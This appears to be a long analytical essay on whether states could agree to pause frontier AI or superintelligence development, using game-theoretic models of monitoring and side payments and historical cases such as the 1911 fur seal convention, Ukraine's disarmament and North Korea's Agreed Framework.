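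Nuclear technology does well on the second count. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI does badly on both counts, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can plan deliveries or military supply lines. To check how a country was using it, inspectors might have to examine its algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which rivals could use to find military weaknesses or copy commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the damage to security from such openness will outweigh the benefits of restraint.

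### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, an earlier and longer version of their trust-dilemma argument, accept that this reasoning probably rules out arms control for AI in general. They think superintelligence is an exception. Building it with current methods would require recognizable AI chips and data centres too large to hide. No army or economy depends on superintelligence yet, because it does not exist. States could also keep the computers that train the most advanced systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors at one site would learn little about the other. They also expect states to tolerate some leaks, because avoiding a race is worth so much.

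This reply is strongest if an agreement bans all training above a certain size, because inspectors could then measure the scale of the computing without asking what it was for. A company training its next commercial model and a government trying to build superintelligence might use the same chips and, for a long time, much the same methods. If an agreement allowed one and banned the other, inspectors could not tell them apart from outside the data centre. They would have to look inside, and the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe would return. A ban on both is easier to inspect, but states give up more civilian benefits under it.

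The most advanced models are also hard to keep out of sensitive places. Vaynman and Volpe mention that in 2024 Anthropic put its Claude model into a top-secret computing environment so that the American nuclear security agency could evaluate its risks. An inspector with full access to such a model would be studying a system that a rival government also uses, even if its developer built it for ordinary customers.

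Katzke and Futerman concede that their argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Either change would make a secret project harder to recognize.

Governments can also make technologies easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. Both choices helped inspectors distinguish missiles from space rockets, though neither was made for that purpose.

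They propose that leading states and companies do something similar on purpose, by running military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks or by giving it technical markers that civilian systems lack. A group of leading powers and firms, which they call an "AI cartel", would set the standards. Separate hardware would support Katzke and Futerman's suggestion to keep sites apart. Markers would do less to catch a determined cheat, who could leave them off, so inspectors would still have to find unmarked systems.

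### Monitoring that deters a cheat

Monitoring gives the victim of cheating time to respond, so it can stop even a state that wants to cheat, against which reassurance is supposed to fail. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) calculates how much monitoring this takes when both governments have prisoner's dilemma preferences. The paper partly tests Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

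In Gan's example, each government values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4. It gets half of that control if both race or both pause, all of it if it races alone, and none if it pauses alone. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which destroys the value of both survival and control, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. In the letters used here, the payoffs are:

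- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose these numbers for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Each government gains 0.7 by cheating if nobody catches it in time. If its rival does, the rival resumes racing and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat is credible because the rival also gets 1.0 by racing, compared with 0.6 if it goes on waiting. Cheating therefore stops paying when the chance of timely detection is at least

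**(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%**

This fraction is also the minimum patience needed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earlier. Detection can be far from certain and still deter cheating, because a cheat has much more to lose than to gain. Nobody makes a side payment, although both governments would cheat without monitoring.

To turn this percentage into an amount of monitoring, let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make about a secret programme. Let w be the response window, the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough to matter. The chance of at least one finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting it to at least 32% gives a floor on monitoring:

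**m ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / w = 0.383 / w**

With a 12-month window, the minimum detection rate is about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

There is also a ceiling, because both governments have to agree to pay. Each gains R − P, or 1.5, from mutual restraint, and monitoring costs each of them 27 times m. Neither will pay more than it gains, so

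**m ≤ (R − P) / 27 ≈ 0.056**

An agreement is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. If one government gains less than the other, its gain sets the limit, unless the other government pays part of its share.

At the floor, monitoring costs each government 0.86, more than the 0.7 it could gain by cheating. A payment of 0.7 for restraint would also remove the temptation to cheat, but someone would still have to check whether each government had held back.

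Deterring a cheat is also much easier than being sure of catching one. At the floor, a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either government would pay for. So two officials could disagree about whether the same inspections were adequate if one wanted a guarantee and the other wanted a deterrent.

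Deterrence also does not settle which outcome the governments will reach. Gan shows that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with the monitoring in place, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too. The payoffs imply how much confidence each government would need with a 12-month window:

| Findings per month | Chance of timely detection | Cost to each government | Confidence needed to comply | Confidence needed for joining to be worthwhile |
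|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 32% | 0.86 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.0375 | 36% | 1.01 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.045 | 42% | 1.22 | 52% | 84% |
| 0.056 | 49% | 1.50 | 36% | 100% |

The last column assumes that a government that joins also complies. At the lowest level of monitoring, a government does equally well by cheating or complying if its rival complies, so any doubt about the rival is enough to make it race. More monitoring makes restraint safer but the agreement more expensive. The best compromise in the table still requires each government to be about 72% confident that the other will comply. Monitoring therefore leaves the governments with a problem of trust, as the threat of retaliation did in Skyrms's game.

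### Why the time to respond shrinks

The response window depends on how quickly a cheat could gain a decisive advantage. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely more on its own slower research.

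If both governments pause, the gap between their systems stays the same, but the computing power available to them keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A government that starts a secret programme later in the pause can therefore use more computing power and catch up faster. A shorter window raises the floor on monitoring, while the ceiling stays at about 0.056:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs |
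|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The floor reaches the ceiling when the window falls to 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9, well short of Plan A's five years. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

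A detection standard that works at the start of a pause can also fail later. Suppose inspectors took ten months to find a secret programme. The leader could still respond in time if the programme had begun at the start of the pause, but if it had begun at month 12, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors found it.

Gan considers two ways to make the agreement last longer. In one, both governments commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify that too. Gan's simulations suggest this would cut the risk during a three-year pause by about a third. In the example, that lowers the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises R from 2.5 to about 2.6. This reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each government will pay for monitoring, so the agreement holds until month 25.5.

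The other is cheaper monitoring. At half the cost, the agreement holds at least until month 31.8. The model stops there because a cheat who started any later could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. At double the cost, no agreement is possible even at the start. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme in response to cheating, the original agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

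More evenly matched rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The governments would not pay for that much at the original price, but at half the price they could at least begin an agreement.

Besides the payoffs, these dates depend on Gan's assumptions that inspectors never raise false alarms, that the leader's own window for cheating stays at 12 months, and that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced systems first after it restarts. So such a breakout is worthwhile for the follower only if a temporary lead is useful.

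Gan's monitoring costs include money and other resources, but not the risk Coe and Vaynman stress, that inspectors might expose secrets. Including it could shorten the agreement considerably. Suppose admitting inspectors reduces each government's gain by 0.5 through lost security. That leaves 1.0 of the gain to spend on monitoring and lowers the ceiling to 0.037 findings per month. The agreement then fails shortly before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the governments will not sign. Keeping military systems away from the inspected sites could therefore help an agreement as much as making the inspections cheaper.

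The agreement also requires that a race be neither too dangerous nor too safe. Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those from the simulation, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After about six months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, with a 28% chance of catastrophe from a race, the threat is credible from the start, but the governments gain so little from restraint that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

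## What happened when states were paid and when they were reassured

A promised payment influences a government only if the government expects to receive it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, the temptation is 1, so a payment of 1 for restraint removes it if the payment is certain. A government that thinks it has only an even chance of being paid would need a promise of 2. But a promise of 2 costs more to keep, so the payer has more reason to break it and the recipient has more reason to doubt it.

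### Rivals who promise to pay each other

Two equal rivals with nobody else to pay them can make binding promises to pay each other an amount, H. The payments cancel if both restrain, but a state that races alone owes the other H. This reduces both the temptation to race and the exposure from restraining by H.

An outside sponsor would have to spend 2H to narrow both gaps by the same amount. Rivals who keep their agreement spend nothing, because only a rival who breaks it has to pay.

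The economist Hal Varian built a general scheme on this idea in 1994. Players announce binding payments for each other's cooperation, then play the game knowing what each has promised. Andreoni and Varian tested it in a laboratory in 1999, using a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S were 9, 6, 3 and 0 for one player and 11, 7, 4 and 0 for the other. Players cooperated 26% of the time without promised payments and 50% of the time with them, according to a follow-up study, *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005).

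Andreoni and Varian's game was a fairly easy test because each player's temptation equaled their exposure. A promise slightly larger than the temptation therefore made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did. Charness and colleagues chose three games in which exposure was larger than temptation. In those games, a promise that covers only the temptation leaves an assurance game, in which the players still have to trust each other.

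The participants were 144 students in California, most with high grades or a background in mathematics or science. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners. Where the two players' figures differ, the results below give player 1's first. The joint gain is the amount that mutual cooperation adds to the two players' combined payoff.

| Game | Temptation | Exposure | Joint gain | Cooperation without promises | Cooperation with promises |
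|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 8 | 20, 16 | 40 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 8, 8 | 16, 16 | 40 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 8, 8 | 24, 28 | 20 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Promises were least effective in Game 3, where players had the most to fear. That game also offered the smallest joint gain, so the experiment cannot show whether fear or the small gain reduced cooperation.

The size of the promises also mattered. In Game 1, if player 1 promises 12 and player 2 promises 16, each needs to be 50% confident that the other will cooperate. If player 2 promises only 12, which just matches player 1's temptation, player 1 needs to be certain. Across the three games, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both promises exceeded the minimum than when at least one only just met it. Yet each player has a reason to promise no more than necessary, because both must pay what they promised if they both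 cooperate.

Equal promises, which result in no net payment, did best or tied for best in every game. In Game 1, when promises were large enough to support cooperation, both players cooperated in 77% of the pairs that promised equal amounts and 40% of the pairs whose promises widened the gap between their earnings, though there were only about 20 pairs of each kind.

The laboratory's computer enforced every promise, but enforcement does not always lead to the best joint result. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied players who can make binding offers of payment that depend on what each of them does. They proved that the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

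Suppose, for example, that T is 6, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 1. Mutual restraint gives the two states 8 in total, the highest possible total. But exposure is only 1, so a state could race alone, pay its rival 1 for restraining, and keep 5, which is more than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. The rival would get 2, the same as in a mutual race. Each state would therefore rather buy the other's restraint than restrain itself, and has reason to write its promises to bring that about. This can happen only when temptation is larger than exposure.

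*Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later reply to Jackson and Wilkie, finds that players can reach efficient outcomes more easily when they take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time.

### Why states find it hard to bind themselves

*Side Payments in World Politics* (Kapstein 2025) starts from the fact that states have no equivalent of the escrow accounts and lawsuits that can make agreements between firms binding, so a government offered a payment will discount it. Rich countries, for example, have given poorer ones billions of dollars less for climate policy than they promised. Kapstein finds that both sides are more likely to keep to the terms if the payment has low economic and political costs. In a summary by Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where he teaches, he recommends thinking of side payments as a continuing "flow", because countries may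 need a reason to stay in an agreement as well as to join it. A government that has to keep paying will probably pay small amounts.

This makes large concessions hard to buy. A payment has to at least match what a state could gain by cheating, so the states that need the largest payments also have the most reason to doubt that the money will come. Yearly payments help if the gains from cheating would also be spread over years, since the payer can stop paying when the recipient cheats and the recipient can stop complying when the payer defaults. They help much less if a single act of cheating could bring a permanent advantage.

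Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, is more sceptical. If an agreement depends on threats that states would really carry out, he argues, side payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation it can sustain. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which later added a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. In his view, the fund largely replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. The treaty also threatened non-members with trade restrictions. Barrett thinks this threat produced much of the cooperation, and that the payments helped make the threat fair.

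The rich countries also had unusually strong reasons to act. The FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a 1988 American government estimate that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by carrying out the protocol's obligations on its own, at a cost of $21 billion. A payer that gains so much has little reason to let the agreement fail over money, so its promise to pay is easier to believe.

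The timing of a payment can matter too. *Transfers in climate action teams* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2025) models payments to countries that gain little from a climate agreement and must first invest in cleaner technology. If the payers cannot commit in advance, cooperation is possible in the widest range of cases when they pay after the investment but before the results are known. Paying for actual emissions reductions costs the least when it works, but it works in fewer cases.

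Four agreements, one on seals and three on nuclear weapons, show how governments have dealt with these problems. Comparing them requires using "racing" to mean hunting at sea, keeping or building weapons, or threatening a neighbour that has disarmed.

### Fur seals in the North Pacific, 1911

Fur seals breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Russia controlled the main breeding islands, while crews from Canada and Japan hunted the seals in open water. Hunters took almost a million skins at sea between 1879 and 1909, according to *The Northern Fur Seal*, published by the American agency NOAA Fisheries. They also failed to recover many of the seals they shot, and 60–80% of the catch was female, so the herds shrank quickly.

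Canada and Japan were each tempted to keep hunting, because a crew that continued while others stopped would have the seals to itself. That temptation would grow if an agreement worked, since a recovering herd is easier to hunt. Each country was also exposed if it stopped and others carried on, because it would give up its catch and the herd would decline anyway.

The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed in July 1911 to ban hunting fur seals at sea. The treaty text, published in the U.S. Government's *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), sets out the compensation. The United States and Russia each had to give 15% of the skins they took on their islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a smaller herd on Robben Island, owed 10% of its skins to each of the other three. If the Americans took 40,000 skins in a year, Canada and Japan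 would get 6,000 each.

The United States also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, and recovered the money by keeping skins of the same value from their later shares.

Several clauses protected the recipients against a payer that stopped harvesting to avoid sharing. Canada and Japan were each entitled to at least 1,000 American skins in any year with a commercial harvest. If the United States banned all harvesting, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could recover with 4% interest when killing resumed. Russia and Japan had to harvest at least 5% of their herds each year during the last ten years of the term, subject to a limit on the killing of young males. These duties lapsed if a herd fell below a set size, which was 100,000 for the American herd.

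This arrangement was well suited to the temptation to hunt at sea because the payment came from the herd. The payment grew as hunting at sea became more attractive, and it would disappear if hunting destroyed the herd. It also came every season, which fits Kapstein's advice.

The convention combined payments with enforcement and trade restrictions. The United States, Russia and Japan agreed to patrol the waters around their herds. Officers of any member could seize another member's vessel on the high seas and hand it over to that member's government for trial. All four members closed their ports to ships hunting seals at sea and banned imports of skins without an official mark. The convention exempted indigenous people hunting from small canoes without firearms, but only if they were not working for somebody else, so a company could not hire them to get around the ban.

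The convention lasted until Japan ended it in October 1941. The herd on the Pribilof Islands, the main American breeding ground, grew from about 200,000 to an estimated 1.5 million in roughly 40 years, according to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961). Scientists later thought the starting figure, a 1912 count of 215,900, was too low. The growth also had other causes. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* credits a five-year ban on sealing Congress passed in 1912, and officials afterwards protected females and took only selected males.

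The 1911 treaty bound its members for 15 years, after which any of them could leave with 12 months' notice. It contains no clause letting a member end the whole agreement on nine months' notice after a violation, although the FAO chapter attributes much of the treaty's success to such a clause. A member that discovered cheating could still have resumed hunting, but the penalties the governments wrote into the treaty were the seizures and the import ban.

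### Ukraine, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine's temptation was what it would gain by keeping the weapons even if Russia left it alone, including prestige, bargaining power and the uranium in the warheads. But keeping them would have meant building its own control system, maintaining ageing weapons and risking isolation from the West. Ukraine's exposure was what it would lose by giving them up if Russia later turned against it. That loss was potentially enormous, though it is uncertain how well weapons that Ukraine could not launch would have protected it.

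In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START I, a treaty on strategic weapons, with a list of conditions that included compensation and security guarantees.

The Trilateral Statement, which the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed in January 1994, set out the compensation. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukrainian power stations. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help with the costs and set aside at least $175 million for Ukraine to dismantle its nuclear forces safely. Because warheads and fuel moved over the same months, neither country had to trust the other enough to deliver its full share first.

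In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances. They promised to respect its borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence, and not to put economic pressure on it. If Ukraine became a victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons, they promised only to seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. They also agreed to consult each other if questions arose about their commitments.

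START inspectors could check the missiles and silos, and after Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check its civilian nuclear material, but nobody could verify whether Russia would respect the border 20 years later.

The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The payment achieved what the payers wanted, but the memorandum gave Ukraine little assurance in the sense used here, because it provided neither evidence of Russia's intentions nor a penalty for breaking the promise. In terms of Kydd's theory of costly gestures, Russia could have signed it without giving up much, whether or not it meant to respect Ukraine.

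The case also shows that the recipient's risk can begin when the payer's ends. Once the warheads were in Russia, Ukraine could not reverse its part of the deal.

### North Korea's Agreed Framework, 1994

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium, and was building two larger ones. In 1993 it refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites that might have shown how much plutonium it had already separated, and then announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal, but by June 1994 the United States was seeking sanctions and considering a military strike.

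North Korea's temptation was probably large. Even if the United States kept its promises, a bomb would give North Korea protection and bargaining power it could not get any other way. Its exposure was large too, because a frozen programme would leave it weaker if the United States remained hostile or the promised goods never came.

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze the three reactors and the plant that separated plutonium. The United States agreed to arrange two modern reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of about $4.6 billion. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also agreed to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with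 nuclear weapons, and both sides would move towards normal relations.

IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen sites, but North Korea did not have to let them establish how much plutonium it had already produced until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. The inspectors also had no right to search the whole country for a secret programme.

The plutonium freeze lasted about eight years. The oil came, though often late. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete for one of them only in August 2002. That October, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Oil shipments stopped after the November delivery. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It tested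 a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Critics of the agreement take this as proof that North Korea accepted the payments and cheated anyway. Defenders reply that the United States was slow to deliver the reactors and improve relations, so North Korea had reason to keep another option open. Both accounts fit the sequence of events and could be true. Defenders can also point out that North Korea never completed its two larger reactors, which would have produced much more plutonium than the small one.

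The deliveries resemble Kapstein's pattern. The payers supplied a modest amount of oil each year but never delivered the reactors, the large payment due years later. The prospect of the reactors may still have influenced North Korea, but each delay would have weakened that influence.

### Argentina and Brazil, 1991

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. Neither is known to have decided to build a bomb, although parts of the Brazilian armed forces ran a secret programme that could have led to one. The two civilian governments therefore probably had little temptation to build a bomb alone, but their exposure was greater, because each would have been at a disadvantage if the other had secretly armed itself.

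Argentina and Brazil began to reassure each other well before they had formal inspections. They signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985, and over the next few years their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly closed a shaft that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

In the Guadalajara agreement of July 1991, Argentina and Brazil committed to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect all their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A further agreement that December brought in the IAEA. Neither country paid the other for restraint, and no outside government offered them anything like the reactors offered to North Korea.

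The system still operates, and neither country has built nuclear weapons. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both governments have also had to deal with the security risks of inspection. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its enrichment centrifuges in full, saying it was protecting its technology, and Brazil and the agency had to negotiate a compromise.

### Whether the cases support the matching argument

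The matching argument predicts that payment or enforcement will be needed where temptation is the obstacle, and assurance where fear is. At first sight the four cases fit fairly well:

| Case | Likely obstacle | Remedies used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Temptation | Shares of the catch, seizures, import ban | Lasted until 1941 |
| Ukraine | Mainly fear of Russia | Fuel, money, written promises | Ukraine disarmed; Russia later attacked it |
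| North Korea | Both | Oil, promised reactors, limited inspection | Partial freeze for eight years, then collapse |
| Argentina and Brazil | Fear of each other | Mutual inspection | Still in force |

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the cases were not chosen at random. They are well known because governments reached an agreement and something memorable followed. They leave out talks that failed before anyone signed and states that gave up a programme without being paid or reassured. Fearon argued more generally that states rarely bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse.

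The second column is also partly guesswork. Nobody can observe a government's temptation to cheat, so writers tend to infer it from what the government did later. They reason that North Korea must have been tempted because it cheated, and that Argentina must have wanted only reassurance because it complied. This makes the matching argument impossible to refute, because every failed inspection regime is classified as a prisoner's dilemma and every successful one as an assurance game.

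Evidence from before an agreement is more useful. The Argentine and Brazilian presidents opened sensitive sites to each other when no treaty required it, which a government planning to cheat would have been reluctant to do. North Korea's refusal in 1993 suggests an intention to cheat, but less clearly, because a state hiding plutonium would have refused, and so might a state afraid to reveal how little it had.

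Comparing paid agreements with unpaid ones can also mislead because governments are more likely to pay in difficult cases. Suppose easy agreements succeed 90% of the time without payment, while hard ones succeed 20% of the time without payment and 50% with it. If governments pay in every hard case and no easy ones, paid agreements will succeed 50% of the time and unpaid ones 90%. Payment will look harmful even though it raised the hard agreements' chance of success by 30 percentage points. North Korea's failure and the success of Argentina and Brazil are therefore weak evidence on whether payment works better than inspection.

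Changes of government are another possible explanation. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the new leaders wanted control over their armed forces. The two countries were also building a common market, which gave each a stake in the other's goodwill. These changes may have created a trust that inspection then helped to preserve. In the North Korean case, the important changes were on the payer's side. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, and a more sceptical administration took office in 2001.

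Outside pressure also explains part of the results. Suppliers of nuclear technology were restricting sales to countries that did not accept full inspection, so the technology was harder for Argentina and Brazil to buy while they kept their programs secret. Ukraine was a new state in economic crisis that needed Western recognition and Russian energy. The seal hunters were under pressure from a shortage of seals. By 1911 they had killed so many that they had less to lose by stopping, even before anyone paid them.

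None of the four cases tests the argument's sharpest predictions, which are about states that receive the wrong remedy. A test would need a strongly tempted state that received only reassurance, or a state that was frightened but not tempted and received only money. Ukraine comes closest to the second, and it supports the narrower claim that money and fuel persuaded a frightened state to disarm without making its fear less justified.

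The timing of events within a case is somewhat better evidence than the final outcome. North Korea froze its reactors soon after the 1994 agreement and moved to restart them within weeks of losing the oil. This suggests that the payments affected its plutonium programme, although the American accusation came at almost the same time and could also have prompted the restart. But the suspected enrichment work began while the oil was still arriving. Paying North Korea to stop an activity that inspectors could see may have left it tempted to pursue another that was hidden from them.

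### Whether payment encourages others to start

If governments pay states to give up dangerous programmes, other states may start programmes to be paid. This risk depends on how much the payer offers. Let k be the cost of starting a programme, v what the programme would be worth to its owner, and B the payment for giving it up. A state with v above k would start a programme even if no payment were on offer. The risk comes from states with v below k, which would start one only if they expected B to be larger than k.

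A payer that offered just v would not attract such states, because the programme would cost them more than they were paid. But the payer may not know v, and the owner can bargain for more. Suppose a programme costs 4 to start and is worth 3 to its owner, while stopping it is worth 11 to the payer. Once the programme exists, any payment between 3 and 11 to stop it leaves both sides better off than if it continued. If they agree on 5, the owner makes a profit of 1 on a programme that would not have been worth starting without the payment.

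The payer could announce that it will pay only for programmes that existed on a certain date, but this is hard to believe because it can still gain 6 by paying 5 to stop a latecomer. A payer that looks further ahead has more reason to refuse, because each state that starts a programme in response to the deal costs another 5 to buy out. Two such imitators would cost 10, which is more than the gain of 6.

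The more dangerous the payer thinks the programme is, the harder it is for the payer to refuse a deal. If stopping the programme were worth 103 instead of 11 and the price stayed at 5, the payer would gain 98, enough to pay 19 imitators the same price. But the price would probably rise, because the owner would know how frightened the payer was. A government that publicly described frontier AI as a threat to human survival would struggle to convince anyone that it would turn down a deal on principle.

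The four cases offer little evidence that payments lead states to start new programmes. The members of the fur seal convention offered nothing to newcomers and closed their markets to skins taken at sea, so a state that started hunting had little prospect of being paid to stop. No state is known to have begun a nuclear programme after 1994 in the hope of getting North Korea's terms. This is weak evidence, because a government with that motive would hide it, and the expense and danger of a nuclear programme would discourage states from starting one for the money anyway.

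A better-documented problem is that a state can sell the same restraint more than once. In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down and disable Yongbyon in return for energy aid worth up to a million tons of fuel oil. In 2012 it agreed to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States offered 240,000 tons of food aid. That deal collapsed within weeks, when North Korea announced a satellite launch. A state that keeps its equipment and expertise can restart for much less than k, so an agreement that only freezes a programme lets the state seek payment again later.

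Frontier AI differs from seals and plutonium in what it costs to begin. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so few states could build a frontier programme just to be paid to give it up. But a state could announce one at little expense, and ordinary commercial data centres could make the announcement look plausible. Something similar may have happened in 1998, when American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. The two governments agreed on access in March 1999, and the United States promised food aid, which it described as separate from the deal. When the inspectors arrived in May, they found empty tunnels.

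## How large an inducement each state would need

There is no measure of what a government would want in return for forgoing frontier AI, as there was for US aid to North Korea, which could be counted in tons of oil and food. The amounts below are calculated from published models of the race and are relative to the value of winning. They show what makes the required inducement larger or smaller, but they are not estimates of what any real government would accept.

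### Payment and confidence at different levels of risk

The August 2026 model behind the crossover probability is the easiest to put numbers on. With a safe win again worth 1 and catastrophe −9, the required-confidence rule becomes

**required confidence = (1 − q − b) / 9q**

where q is the chance of catastrophe and b is the payment, as a fraction of a safe win. Here are the results for several payments:

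| Chance of catastrophe | No payment | Payment of 0.2 | Payment of 0.5 | Payment of 0.7 | Payment of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | no level is enough | no level is enough | no level is enough | no level is enough | 17% |
| 5% | no level is enough | no level is enough | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 78% | 44% | 22% | 0% |
| 11% | 90% | 70% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| 15% | 63% | 48% | 26% | 11% | 0% |
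| 20% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 6% | 0% |

A state that puts the risk at 5% needs an inducement of at least 0.5, the size of its temptation, before it will restrain. At 0.5 it must be certain that its rival will restrain too. At 0.7 it needs about 56% confidence, and at 0.95, which covers its whole exposure, it needs none. Above the 10% crossover there is no temptation to offset, so the first column shows a pure assurance problem.

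That problem is worst just past the crossover. At an 11% risk, a state that trusts its rival not to race gains only 0.1 over racing if it is right and loses 0.89 if it is wrong, so it needs odds of about nine to one that the rival will hold back. At a 20% risk, it gains 1 if it is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong, so slightly worse than even odds are enough.

The amount that assurance can save a payer follows the same pattern. A state with no trust in its rival needs a payment of 1 − q, while a state that is certain its rival will comply needs 1 − 10q, or nothing above the crossover. At a 2% risk the two payments are 0.98 and 0.8, so perfect inspection saves only 0.18 and most of the payment is still needed. At 10% they are 0.9 and zero, so perfect inspection replaces the whole payment. The saving is largest there, at 0.9, and falls to 0.8 at a 20% risk.

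Near the crossover, a small change in a government's estimate of the risk also changes which remedy works. A government that puts the risk at 9% needs a payment of at least 0.1, however good the inspections are, while one that puts it at 11% needs only inspections. A payer that cannot tell which government it faces could offer both. A payment of 0.2, with inspections good enough to give 88% confidence, is enough for any government that puts the risk at 9% or more.

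These figures assume that a state can still use the money after losing the race, but a rival with superintelligence could seize the money or stop the payer from sending it. If the payment has value only when the rival also restrains, a state that sees a 5% risk needs 83% confidence in the rival's restraint for a payment of 0.7 and 68% for 0.95. Even with a payment of 2, twice the value of winning, it needs 39%.

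### When the follower needs payment and the leader needs assurance

In the August model, both states have the same chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead and find four "worlds", depending on how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence. As before, a pause means slower development rather than a stop. The last column below applies the matching argument to each world.

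| World | What the states do | What would produce a mutual pause |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Payment or a penalty for at least one state |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Assurance |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Payment or a penalty for the follower |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Nothing |

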